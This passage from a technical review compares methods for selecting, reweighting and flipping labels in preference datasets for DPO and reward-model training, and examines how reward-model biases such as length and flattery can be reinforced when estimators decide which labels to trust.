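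The weak correlation between outside and implicit gaps resolves part of the dispute. "Keep large gaps" and "keep small gaps" are opposites only if both refer to the same kind of gap, so a rule that keeps large outside gaps and a rule that keeps small implicit gaps can both select useful data. If the two kinds of gap were unrelated, one in ten of the pairs in the lowest tenth by implicit gap would also be in the highest tenth by outside gap. Huang and colleagues trained on the 40% of pairs with the largest outside gaps, and separately on the 40% with the smallest absolute implicit gaps. Both subsets gave better results than a random 40%.

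### The same gap in both directions

Deng and colleagues also tested large, near-zero and negative gaps from the same source. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with DPO on 2,000 pairs at a time. The table shows win rates as judged by GPT-4.

| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest outside gaps | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
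| Outside gaps near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative outside gaps | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest implicit gaps | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Pairs with near-zero gaps did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, and pairs with the most negative gaps did much worse. Pairs with large gaps beat random pairs in only four of the six. On Reddit summaries, the pairs with the largest implicit gaps were clearly worse than a random sample, so a single source of gap estimates is unreliable even for choosing easy pairs. BeeS was the only method that did well on all three datasets.

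Training loss fell as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones. The most negative pairs are difficult only for a model that has learned from the rest of the data.

Qi and colleagues found that selecting the smallest implicit gaps helped, although these results seem to rule that out. They scored four datasets with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been through several rounds of DPO. They used DPO on the lowest 10% to train a different model, the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

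| Dataset | Pairs in full set | Smallest implicit gaps, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

The gains over random selection are 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so any single gain could be noise, although all four are positive. Qi and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward models on the same selections. These models scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher on RewardBench than models trained on random selections, but on three of the four datasets they scored lower than models trained on the full data.

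Deng and colleagues found that training on the UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit gaps cut the win rate from 83% to 37%, while Qi and colleagues found that training on the tenth of the dataset with the lowest gaps worked slightly better than training on a random sample. The most likely reason is that they computed the gaps with different models. Deng and colleagues' scorer was trained on a sample of UltraFeedback, so a negative gap marks a pair that contradicts the dataset's general pattern. Qi and colleagues' scorer was trained on other preferences, so its gaps may have little to do with whether a label is right.

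The reward models' accuracy supports this explanation. If most labels in the lowest tenth were wrong, reward models trained on them should rank test pairs worse than chance, as the Fudan group's did after training on the lowest tenth of HH-RLHF. Qi and colleagues' models ranked 71–76% of RewardBench pairs correctly, so most of their training labels were probably right. Deng and colleagues also made a more extreme selection, about 3% of UltraFeedback compared with 10%.

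It is less clear what kind of pairs such a scorer does give small gaps. Length is part of the answer, since the responses in the selected Skywork pairs were about 7% longer than average. When Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the longest 10% of Skywork pairs, it scored 73.0% on RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for random pairs and 75.9% for the pairs with the smallest gaps. Length could therefore account for a little over a quarter of the gain over random pairs. Dividing each response's implicit reward by its length before selecting gave 74.2%. Changing the scorer mattered less. Using two models from the Gemma 2 family gave 74.9%, and using two from the Tulu 3 family gave 75.0%.

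### How much the other two filters gained

For their main experiments, Deng and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B on 6,000 selected pairs, 10% of the data. They used UltraFeedback and a variant whose responses came from the instruction-tuned Llama. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Pairs used for training | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct | Variant, base | Variant, instruct |
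|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| Largest outside gaps | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Largest implicit gaps | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| BeeS | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| All pairs | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

BeeS beats random selection by 5 to 10 points and the full data by 1 to 4. On UltraFeedback the implicit gap alone does practically as well, and on the variant the outside gap alone comes close. Combining them seems useful mainly because it protects against relying on the wrong source, which a developer can't identify in advance. With other models, the gain over the full data ranged from 8.0 points for Mistral-7B to 0.2 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Deng and colleagues did not repeat their runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

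The same selection helped when the model generated new training pairs itself. Over three rounds of DPO with the instruction-tuned Llama, keeping 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs in each round raised the final length-corrected win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%.

Instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B wrote responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and the reward model ArmoRM labelled them. Huang and colleagues kept 40% of the pairs, about 24,000, and used SimPO to train each model on its own responses. Compared with a random 40%, selection by alignment potential raised Llama's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points and its Arena-Hard score by 4.7. Gemma gained 6.2 and 7.1 points on the same benchmarks.

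Their theorem supports a different rule, which is to train on the pair whose implicit gap is furthest from the true reward gap. It shows that this needs less than half as many steps as uniform sampling to reach the same error. The proof assumes that the true rewards are known and that every response has its own adjustable score. It also uses signed gaps, so pair D in the invented set would come first, with a distance of 8, whereas alignment potential gives it zero. A strong contradiction like this shows that the model being trained is wrong if the rewards are perfect, but if they come from a fallible reward model, the label may be wrong instead. Huang and colleagues' more cautious version uses absolute values, and their check with GPT-4 supports it. They sampled 1,000 pairs from the top 10% under each formula, and GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often when the formula used absolute values.

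### Imitating the better response in a near-tie

MixDPO favors pairs with large gaps for DPO training. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three ranges of rating gap, and larger gaps gave better results. The paper attributes this to DPO rewarding only the difference between two responses. When the responses are very similar, the probability of both can fall during training as long as the rejected one falls faster. SFT avoids this by directly raising the probability of the chosen response.

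With a threshold of 0.5, 7,387 pairs, or 12% of UltraFeedback, went to SFT. GPT-4.1 was the judge.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.7 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 5.55 |

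Llama's Arena-Hard score fell by almost four points, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. Llama's uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 22 points above its length-corrected one, so much of that gain probably comes from longer answers.

The method is very sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered Llama's length-corrected win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, below plain DPO. At 1.5, half the pairs went to SFT and the win rate was 3.8%, about where the model had started before preference training. When the experimenters swapped the tenth of the pairs that had the smallest rating gaps for the next tenth, the win rate fell to 8.7%. If the gain is real, it depends on a narrow band of near-ties, and a single run is weak evidence for that.

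Using the reward gap from an outside Skywork model instead of the rating gap gave 7.1%. The paper attributes this poor result to the reward model, but the run also used a learning rate one tenth of that in the main experiment, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### How all four can report gains

The four papers differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| | BeeS | Alignment potential | Smallest implicit gap | MixDPO |
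|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the gap | Reward model and small DPO model | Reward model and starting model | Separate DPO model | Ratings in the dataset |
| Source of the labels | People, GPT-4 or a reward model | A reward model | People or automated scoring | The same ratings |
| Main training loss | DPO | SimPO | DPO, or a reward model's loss | DPO, then SFT |
| Share kept | 10% | 40% | 10% | All |
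| Main comparison | All pairs, random 10% | Random 40% | All pairs, random 10% | DPO on all pairs |

What a small gap can mean depends on the source of the labels. In the data for alignment potential, the reward model that measures the outside gap also chose the winner, so that gap can't be negative. MixDPO's rating gap can't be negative either, and its smallest values are near-ties. Qi and colleagues' smallest gaps can include pairs where the score strongly contradicts the label. So "difficult" covers near-ties in one paper and disputed labels in another.

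When a selected subset beats the full dataset, the selection rule may also not be the reason. Training on 10% of the data for the same number of passes gives a tenth as many updates, and less training can itself help. Random subsets beat the full dataset on Skywork in Qi and colleagues' DPO runs, and on Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback in Deng and colleagues' smaller experiment. Isolating the rule's effect therefore requires a comparison with a random subset of the same size.

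Scores also can't be compared directly across papers. For Llama-3-8B trained with plain DPO on UltraFeedback, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 17.3% in the BeeS paper, 18.2% in Gao and colleagues' comparison and 9.4% in the MixDPO paper. The last two figures probably describe the same publicly released model under different judges. Gains of the same size are therefore not directly comparable when the judges differ.

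The best pairs may lie between the extremes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated each pair's influence, which is how closely the direction of its update matches that of the average update from a validation set. They split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued DPO training on each. Only the middle group produced steady improvement. The low-influence group pushed the average reward gap on test pairs below zero, and the high-influence group led to overfitting, in which a few gaps grew very large while many others shrank.

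For a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the correlation between influence and the implicit gap was 0.67, so medium gaps may be the best choice for that model. The researchers also found that a pair can help one model and harm another. This is consistent with the strong correlation between models of different sizes, because two models can rank pairs in the same order and still benefit from different parts of the ranking.

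### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test of the selection rules would start every run from the same model and use the same responses, labels, judge and number of training updates. Each rule would also select the same number of pairs, because raising the minimum gap leaves fewer pairs to train on. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum rating gap from one to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The average rating of the rejected responses also fell from 3.70 to 0.92, so the model was learning to avoid much worse answers.

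Each rule would also need its own search over β and the learning rate, with the same budget for all, because fixed settings could favour either large-gap or small-gap selection. Large-gap pairs stop producing useful updates sooner, and a smaller β delays this. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, Deng and colleagues matched the results of training on the full variant of UltraFeedback with 3,000 selected pairs. But with that β and 6,000 large-gap pairs from the original UltraFeedback, training for two passes sometimes led to repeated or garbled text, and win rates dropped by more than 10 points. A lower learning rate or stopping after one pass prevented this.

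The most informative experiment would be to score every pair with every estimator, then train on the highest, middle and lowest tenth under each, as well as on random tenths, using several random seeds. Running DPO and SFT on the same tenths would test MixDPO's claim separately from the choice of pairs. Most importantly, the experiment would show whether pairs with the lowest implicit gaps help or harm training when only the scorer changes. Deng and colleagues' results conflict most directly with Qi and colleagues' on this point.

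## Whether the estimates carry the model's own biases

Deng and colleagues' results probably conflict with Qi and colleagues' because they used different models to compute the gaps. The gaps a model computes reflect its biases as well as the quality of the responses. If it has learned to favour long answers, it gives a low gap to pairs in which the short answer won. A method that drops, flips or discounts those pairs then passes the bias on to the next model.

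If the labels favour long answers, a reward model trained on them will too, even without any adjustment to the pairs. Below, "reinforcement" means strengthening a bias beyond this, so that a feature such as length has more weight in the retrained model than it had in the original labels.

### A preference for length in 1,000 pairs

Suppose the responses in 1,000 pairs differ only in length, and annotators choose the longer one 600 times. An estimator fitted exactly to these choices gives the longer response a 60% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score difference of log(600/400) = 0.405. The reward gap is then 0.405 in the 600 pairs where the longer response won and −0.405 in the other 400.

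A developer adjusts the pairs using these gaps and trains a new model whose scores also depend only on length. The table shows the result of that training.

| Treatment of the pairs | Score difference in favour of the longer response | Probability that the longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.405 | 0.600 |
| Soft labels from the estimator, as in LSAM | 0.405 | 0.600 |
| RE-PO, with q held at 0.9 | 0.511 | 0.625 |
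| Fixed margin of 1 | 0.733 | 0.675 |
| Margin equal to the gap, as in the Fudan study | 0.811 | 0.692 |
| Half weight for negative gaps | 1.099 | 0.750 |
| MADPO, with the settings used earlier | 1.614 | 0.834 |
| Dropping or flipping negative gaps | no limit | towards 1 |

Soft labels set the target to 60% for the longer response in every pair, so the score difference stays at 0.405. With a margin equal to the gap, the loss depends on the new score difference minus 0.405. The labels are still split 600 to 400, so this quantity settles at 0.405 and the score difference doubles to 0.81. Halving the weight of the negative-gap pairs makes the labels count as 600 against 200. After dropping or flipping those pairs, no label favours the shorter response, and the score difference grows until training stops.

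The fixed margin reinforces the bias even without an estimator. Training ends when the two groups of pairs push equally hard in total, so each of the 400 pairs must push 1.5 times as hard as each of the 600. A margin makes the pushes more alike, so reaching that ratio takes a larger score difference.

Each time the developer computes new margins with the latest model and trains again on the original labels, the score difference rises by another 0.405. The probability rises from 0.69 to 0.77, then to 0.84, 0.88 and, in the fifth round, 0.92. The Fudan group computed its margins only once, so its method stops at the first step. Methods in which a model repeatedly labels its own new responses are more exposed to this effect. *CREAM* (2024) reports that overconfident labelling in such methods causes unreliable preference data to accumulate, particularly with small models of about 7 billion parameters.

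Ranking accuracy doesn't reveal this kind of reinforcement because it depends only on which response scores higher. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) warns that a reward model trained on all of its own predicted labels performs the same as before, so its method keeps only the confident predictions. In the length example, training on the predicted labels would leave accuracy at 60% while the model's confidence rose from 60% to nearly 100%. That rise matters for reinforcement learning and DPO, which also respond to the size of the difference between scores.

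The arithmetic is the same whether the 400 labels that favour the shorter response are correct or mistaken. As in the earlier example with 100 pairs, the estimator's scores do not show which is the case, and held-out estimates would not either.

### When length competes with quality

Real responses also differ in quality, and when they do, flipping can remove a length bias. Suppose one response in each of 1,000 pairs is clearly better, and the better response is longer in half of the pairs. The table compares two groups of annotators. For both groups, the estimator learns the annotators' choices exactly, and the developer flips the label on every pair with a negative gap.

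| | Better response chosen when it is longer | Better response chosen when it is shorter | Longer response chosen, before and after flipping | Better response chosen, before and after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality matters more | 90% | 70% | 600, then 500 | 800, then 1,000 |
| Length matters more | 80% | 40% | 700, then 1,000 | 600, then 500 |

In the first row, the longer response again wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, but the estimator scores the better response higher in every pair, so flipping removes the length bias completely. In the second row, the estimator scores the longer response higher in every pair, so flipping removes all the information about quality instead. The effect of flipping therefore depends on which feature the estimator weights more when the two conflict, and can't be predicted from the share of labels that favour long responses.

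Bias affects near-ties most, because the responses differ too little in quality to outweigh it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers annotators whose condition while working shifts their choices in a consistent direction. If the shift moves the preference on a pair from 0.50 to 0.53, a reward model that fits the labels learns a score difference of 0.12, and collecting more labels with the same bias doesn't average it out. This difference has little effect under the plain loss, but it determines the sign of the gap, so flipping labels to match the sign would treat a 53% preference as certain.

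An estimator can pass on its weaknesses as well as its own preferences. Selective DPO dropped many maths pairs because they were difficult for its reference models, and Mistral's maths score fell.

The invented 60% is close to real data. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) divided HH-RLHF's helpfulness validation pairs by length. Annotators had chosen the longer response in 3,492 of 6,121 pairs, or 57%. Some of those longer responses were presumably better, so this figure alone doesn't measure bias.

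### Biases in trained reward models

Measuring a bias requires changing one feature of a response while keeping the rest as constant as possible. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature. The model then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had gone through rewriting. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided which was better.

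The reward models preferred the answer with list formatting in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. Averaged over the five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The disagreement rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for formatting, because people also liked the formatted answers. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices.

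All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the biases there. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They conclude that reward models may amplify small regularities in the data into much stronger preferences.

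The comparison between 65.5% and 89.5% is weaker evidence of amplification than it looks. A reward model that had learned a 65.5% preference exactly, and nothing else about the two answers, would score the formatted answer higher in 100% of pairs, since counting wins records only the sign of the score gap, not its size. The negative correlation with human choices is better evidence, because copying the annotators' average taste would not produce opposite signs. However, the training pairs and the rewritten pairs differ in more than the five features.

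Flipping and dropping depend on the sign of the estimated gap. If a developer applied one of these reward models to the rewritten pairs and flipped every label with a negative gap, about 39% of the majority's choices would change. The share should be lower for ordinary pairs, which also differ in accuracy and relevance. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the biases directly, but any estimate of how many wrong flips those biases would cause in an ordinary dataset is an inference.

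### Errors that an ensemble shares

Averaging several reward models removes errors that differ from model to model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much the models differ. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each language model into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

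On ordinary validation pairs, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they ranked 71.4% of pairs of Reddit summaries correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The reward models differed more when one of them chose the best of several new responses and the others scored its choice. The table gives the average scores for Reddit summaries at the largest size.

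| Candidates | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining seed | Score from models with other pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

With 64 candidates, 89% of the apparent improvement remains when models with the same pretraining seed score the choice, and 76% remains when models with other seeds score it. The same-seed models score the choice too highly because they share errors that come from pretraining.

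Choosing between two candidate summaries is the case closest to scoring a preference pair. Two models from the same pretraining run chose the same summary 86% of the time, compared with 78% for two models from different runs. An ensemble from a single pretraining run therefore shows about a third fewer disagreements than one from separate runs. The Fudan group's ten reward models all started from the same Llama 2 and differed only in the order of their training data. The strong correlation between implicit gaps from two sizes of Llama 3.2 may have a similar cause, since models of one family tend to share much of their training.

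Separate pretraining doesn't remove every shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning, using ensembles with five pretraining seeds. In the preference data for helpfulness, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses were lists. After training, about 50% of the language model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the chosen summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. A language model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The members of each ensemble shared the same tendencies, so averaging their scores didn't prevent these changes.

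These experiments tested responses from language models optimised against the rewards, not the scoring of training pairs for flipping or reweighting. Optimisation moves responses far from the training data, where Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Training pairs stay close to that data, so this failure should be rarer among them, but a habit that the annotators share can still affect every member.

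Diverse ensembles still did better than single models. When choosing among 64 candidate summaries, they picked one that beat the starting model's summary 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from one pretraining run and 85.3% for single models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. A separate language model not trained on this data found more cases in which further optimisation made responses worse, so a judge trained on the same labels can miss errors it shares with the estimator.

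### Contested pairs and minority views

Some labels contradict the estimator because people want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed substantially about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They examined samples of these pairs and recorded the causes, often several per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in a response contributed to only 14% and 24%. Overall, more than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as style, complexity or an unclear prompt.

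If a reward model gave contested pairs small score gaps, a developer could give those pairs soft labels or leave them out. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each model's scores separated strongly contested pairs from agreed ones. The figures in the table are the probability that a random contested pair looks more contested than a random agreed pair, with 0.5 being chance.

| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
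|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on every annotator's label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.400 | – |
| Mean and variance of the reward | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | 0.648 |

The first four models output a single score, and the test treats a small gap between scores as a sign of a contested pair. All four did slightly worse than chance, even the one trained on every annotator's label. The last two models predict both the average judgement and how much people's judgements vary. They did better, but training them required several annotators per pair, and 0.65 still leaves many contested pairs undetected. This is direct evidence that a reward gap doesn't measure agreement. A method that treats a large positive gap as a reliable label,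 or a large negative one as a mistake, will therefore favour one side on some matters of taste.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this choice deliberately in *When Preferences Diverge*, which applies DPO to image generators. They call a label a minority label if it is a mistake or reflects a valid taste that few people share. One of their prompts asks for a fantasy illustration of a girl who used to be a cat. The dataset's label favours the right-hand image, but when they asked 25 people, 18 preferred the left-hand one and 7 agreed with the label.

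Their method, Adaptive-DPO, gives both kinds of minority label less weight. It computes each pair's gap Δ, before multiplying by β, under the current model and running averages of its earlier versions. With ρ as a scaling factor, the weight is

w = 1 / (1 + k · u), where u = variance of Δ · [1 − average of σ(ρ · Δ)].

The first factor in u is large when the models disagree about the size of the gap, and the second is large when they contradict the label. Suppose 25 people label the cat-girl pair, the 18 majority labels have u = 0, and the 7 others have u = 0.1. With k = 10, one of the paper's settings, the minority labels get half weight. The majority's share of the total weight rises from 72% to 84%, although all 25 people reported their taste correctly. The margin also shrinks as u grows, which favours the majority further.

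Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a label keeps its full weight if every version of the model contradicts it by exactly the same amount. The method therefore gives unstable contradictions less weight than stable ones, although a stable contradiction could just as well be a mistake.

The results are good by the paper's measures. On ImageReward, an automatic score for generated images, the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 model reached 0.43 with Adaptive-DPO and 0.16 with ordinary DPO. After the experimenters flipped 20% of the labels at random, the scores were 0.34 and 0.00. But ImageReward and the three other measures each give an image one score for all viewers, so they would not show whether the new model served the 7 people worse.

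*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for a cultural minority using only the pairs with a negative gap, where a general reward model contradicts the minority's label. This keeps about a half or a third of the data. The reasoning is that contradiction shows a distinctive preference, whereas pairs on which the two agree show a generic one. A flipping method would reverse exactly the labels that this method keeps, and the gap alone does not show which method is right.

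### Evidence that many rejected labels are wrong

A fair defence of flipping is that real datasets contain many plain mistakes, which even a biased estimator can find. GPT-4 also rejected 84% of the labels in the Fudan group's lowest-scoring validation pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped every label that its model contradicted, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in the Reddit summaries. On both datasets, DPO improved the starting model more after flipping than with the original labels. *RLTHF* infers that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled.

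That inference is reasonable but indirect, since responses can improve on average while the bias gets stronger. In the first row of the quality and length table, flipping improves the labels and removes the bias. If a dataset contained many such pairs and some near-ties, flipping could raise the average quality while also teaching the model always to prefer the longer answer in a near-tie. *RLTHF* used the flipped labels as the ground truth for all its experiments, so later comparisons with them could not expose the estimator's mistakes. Yeh and Li's benchmark also had a contrary result on HH-RLHF, where flipping by an ensemble did worse than no cleaning.

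Agreement with GPT-4 is weaker evidence for an estimate on features where language models share a bias. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, preferred the flattering answer in about 75–85% of pairs on average, compared with about 50% for people. Their choices also differed strongly from people's on length and vagueness. In *Diverging Preferences*, a language-model judge picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed (74% and 73% of pairs in MultiPref). When annotators disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. A clear verdict from such a judge therefore doesn't show that the original label was a mistake.

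Human review gives more direct support. Min and colleagues used a length-bias detector to select 100 suspicious pairs from the original HH-RLHF data, and people then checked the labels.

| | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious pairs | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random pairs | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The detector finds mistakes, but flipping all 100 suspicious labels would correct 47 and make 38 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only nine. It would also impose a preference on 15 ties. These were the most suspicious pairs out of thousands, so flipping labels further down the list would probably produce a worse ratio of corrections to new errors.

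### Measuring a bias before and after

The most direct test would measure a specific bias in a model trained on the original labels and again in a model trained after flipping or reweighting by reward gap. None of the main studies of these methods did this. Answers from the Fudan group's model became longer after flipping, but the extra length could have been useful.

The closest experiment is by Min and colleagues, who added a known bias to the data. They took 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In a second dataset, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more flattering response. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset and tried to find the altered labels.

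Their detector uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a validation set would change if one training pair had slightly more weight. For length bias, the validation set contained only pairs in which annotators had chosen the shorter response. A training pair is suspicious if giving it more weight would raise the loss on this set. The detector gave an altered pair a higher suspicion score than an unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery.

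Other detectors that ranked pairs by a score reached only about 60%. One of them used the reward model's confidence in the given label, which follows directly from the reward gap. This is the best available evidence on whether reward gaps can find labels that reflect a bias. The result may be poor partly because the reward model had trained on the same pairs for four passes, which pulls the gaps towards the altered labels.

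Min and colleagues then flipped labels that the influence functions had flagged and retrained the model. They report that even a small number of flips significantly improved accuracy on pairs in which the shorter response had won, and on pairs in which the less flattering one had won. So flipping can reduce a bias when the detector's target comes from outside the model. But each set tests for bias in only one direction. A reward model that always preferred the shorter response would score 100% on the first set, so the gain doesn't rule out a new bias towards short answers.

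Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, tested a biased estimator in data selection. They trained a separate reward model for each of several qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, and kept the pairs whose labels agreed best with the other qualities' models. To reduce length bias, they trained these models on a more even mix of pairs won by longer and shorter responses, and added a length term to the loss. Selection worked worse without these corrections. As printed, though, the same length term appears in both the loss and the final gap, so it would cancel in a fully trained model that can represent length. The even mix doesn't have this problem. The experiment compared the quality of the final responses but did not measure length bias, so it supports the concern about biased estimates only indirectly.

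Bharadwaj and colleagues measured biases before and after retraining, but they added new pairs and left the existing labels unchanged. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to include it, and trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen response. The reward model's average rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The response with the feature is always the rejected one in the added pairs, so the reward model learns to score the feature down even where people like it or don't mind it.

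Correcting a bias toward one feature can also shift the bias to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama by reinforcement learning with a penalty on length. The responses became shorter as intended, but expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level.

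Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses cannot show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature, even if the true quality of every response is known. Detecting the difference requires tracking several features in the responses that the newly trained model writes. They surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none had enough reported evidence to show whether the bias had been removed or moved. The same problem applies to flipping and reweighting, because a lower preference for length on a fixed set of pairs would not show that the next model is less biased overall.

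## Checking the estimate against something outside the model

An estimator cannot be used to detect a bias that it shares with its labels, so four methods add information from another source. One uses a judgement about which of two preferences is stronger, another a rule that rewording a prompt should not change the verdict, a third a correction for length, and the fourth a set of trusted pairs. All four still rely on a model at some point, and each helps against a bias only if the information it adds is free of that bias.

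### Asking which of two preferences is stronger

People struggle to put a number on preference strength, but they may find it easier to compare two preferences. Chittepu and colleagues built DPO-PoP on such comparisons (PoP stands for "preference over preference"). Each training example contains two preference pairs, usually with different prompts, and a label for which preference is stronger. Write Δ₁ for the gap of the pair with the stronger preference and Δ₂ for the gap of the other pair. The loss is

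loss = −log σ(Δ₁ − m), where m equals Δ₂, limited to the range from 0 to 10.

Training treats m as a constant, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. A slowly updated copy of the model computes m, so m doesn't jump between steps.

Suppose the chosen response in one pair gives the right boiling point of water and the rejected one is wrong by 50 degrees. In a second pair, the chosen summary is only a little tidier than the rejected one. The judge rates the first preference as stronger, but the model's gap is 0.5 for the first pair and 1.2 for the second, which is the wrong order. With a margin of 1.2, the push on the first pair is 0.668, compared with 0.378 under plain DPO. If the first pair's gap later reaches 3, the push is still 0.142, compared with 0.047 under plain DPO. The second pair gets no push from this comparison, because a pair trains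 the model only in comparisons where it has the stronger preference.

How often that happens depends on how the developer matches the pairs. Chittepu and colleagues used twice as many comparisons as there were pairs. If the developer draws both pairs in a comparison at random, each pair appears in four comparisons on average. The strongest pair trains the model in all four, a pair of middling strength in two and the weakest in none, so random sampling also reweights the pairs by strength. Iterative sampling matches each pair with two weaker ones, which makes weak and strong preferences count about equally.

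The main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on UltraFeedback and took the strength comparisons from the dataset's ratings. The table shows the win rate against plain DPO, as judged by UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Test pairs ranked correctly | Win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | – | 11.7 | 75.5 |
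| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 54.9 | 11.7 | 75.8 |
| Margin equal to the rating gap | 71.9 | 61.3 | 12.4 | 77.5 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative sampling | 80.0 | 57.8 | 12.3 | 76.7 |
| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 71.1 | 62.4 | 14.2 | 78.9 |

Iterative sampling's ranking accuracy on test pairs is nine points higher than random sampling's, but it generates worse responses. It ranks more of the weak preferences correctly and fewer of the strong ones, and Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfits noise in the weak ones. They support this with an error bound that loosens as margins shrink. The bound requires every margin to be above zero, though, and DPO-PoP sets negative margins to zero. Random sampling generates the best responses, but its win-rate lead over rating margins is about as large as the reported uncertainty.

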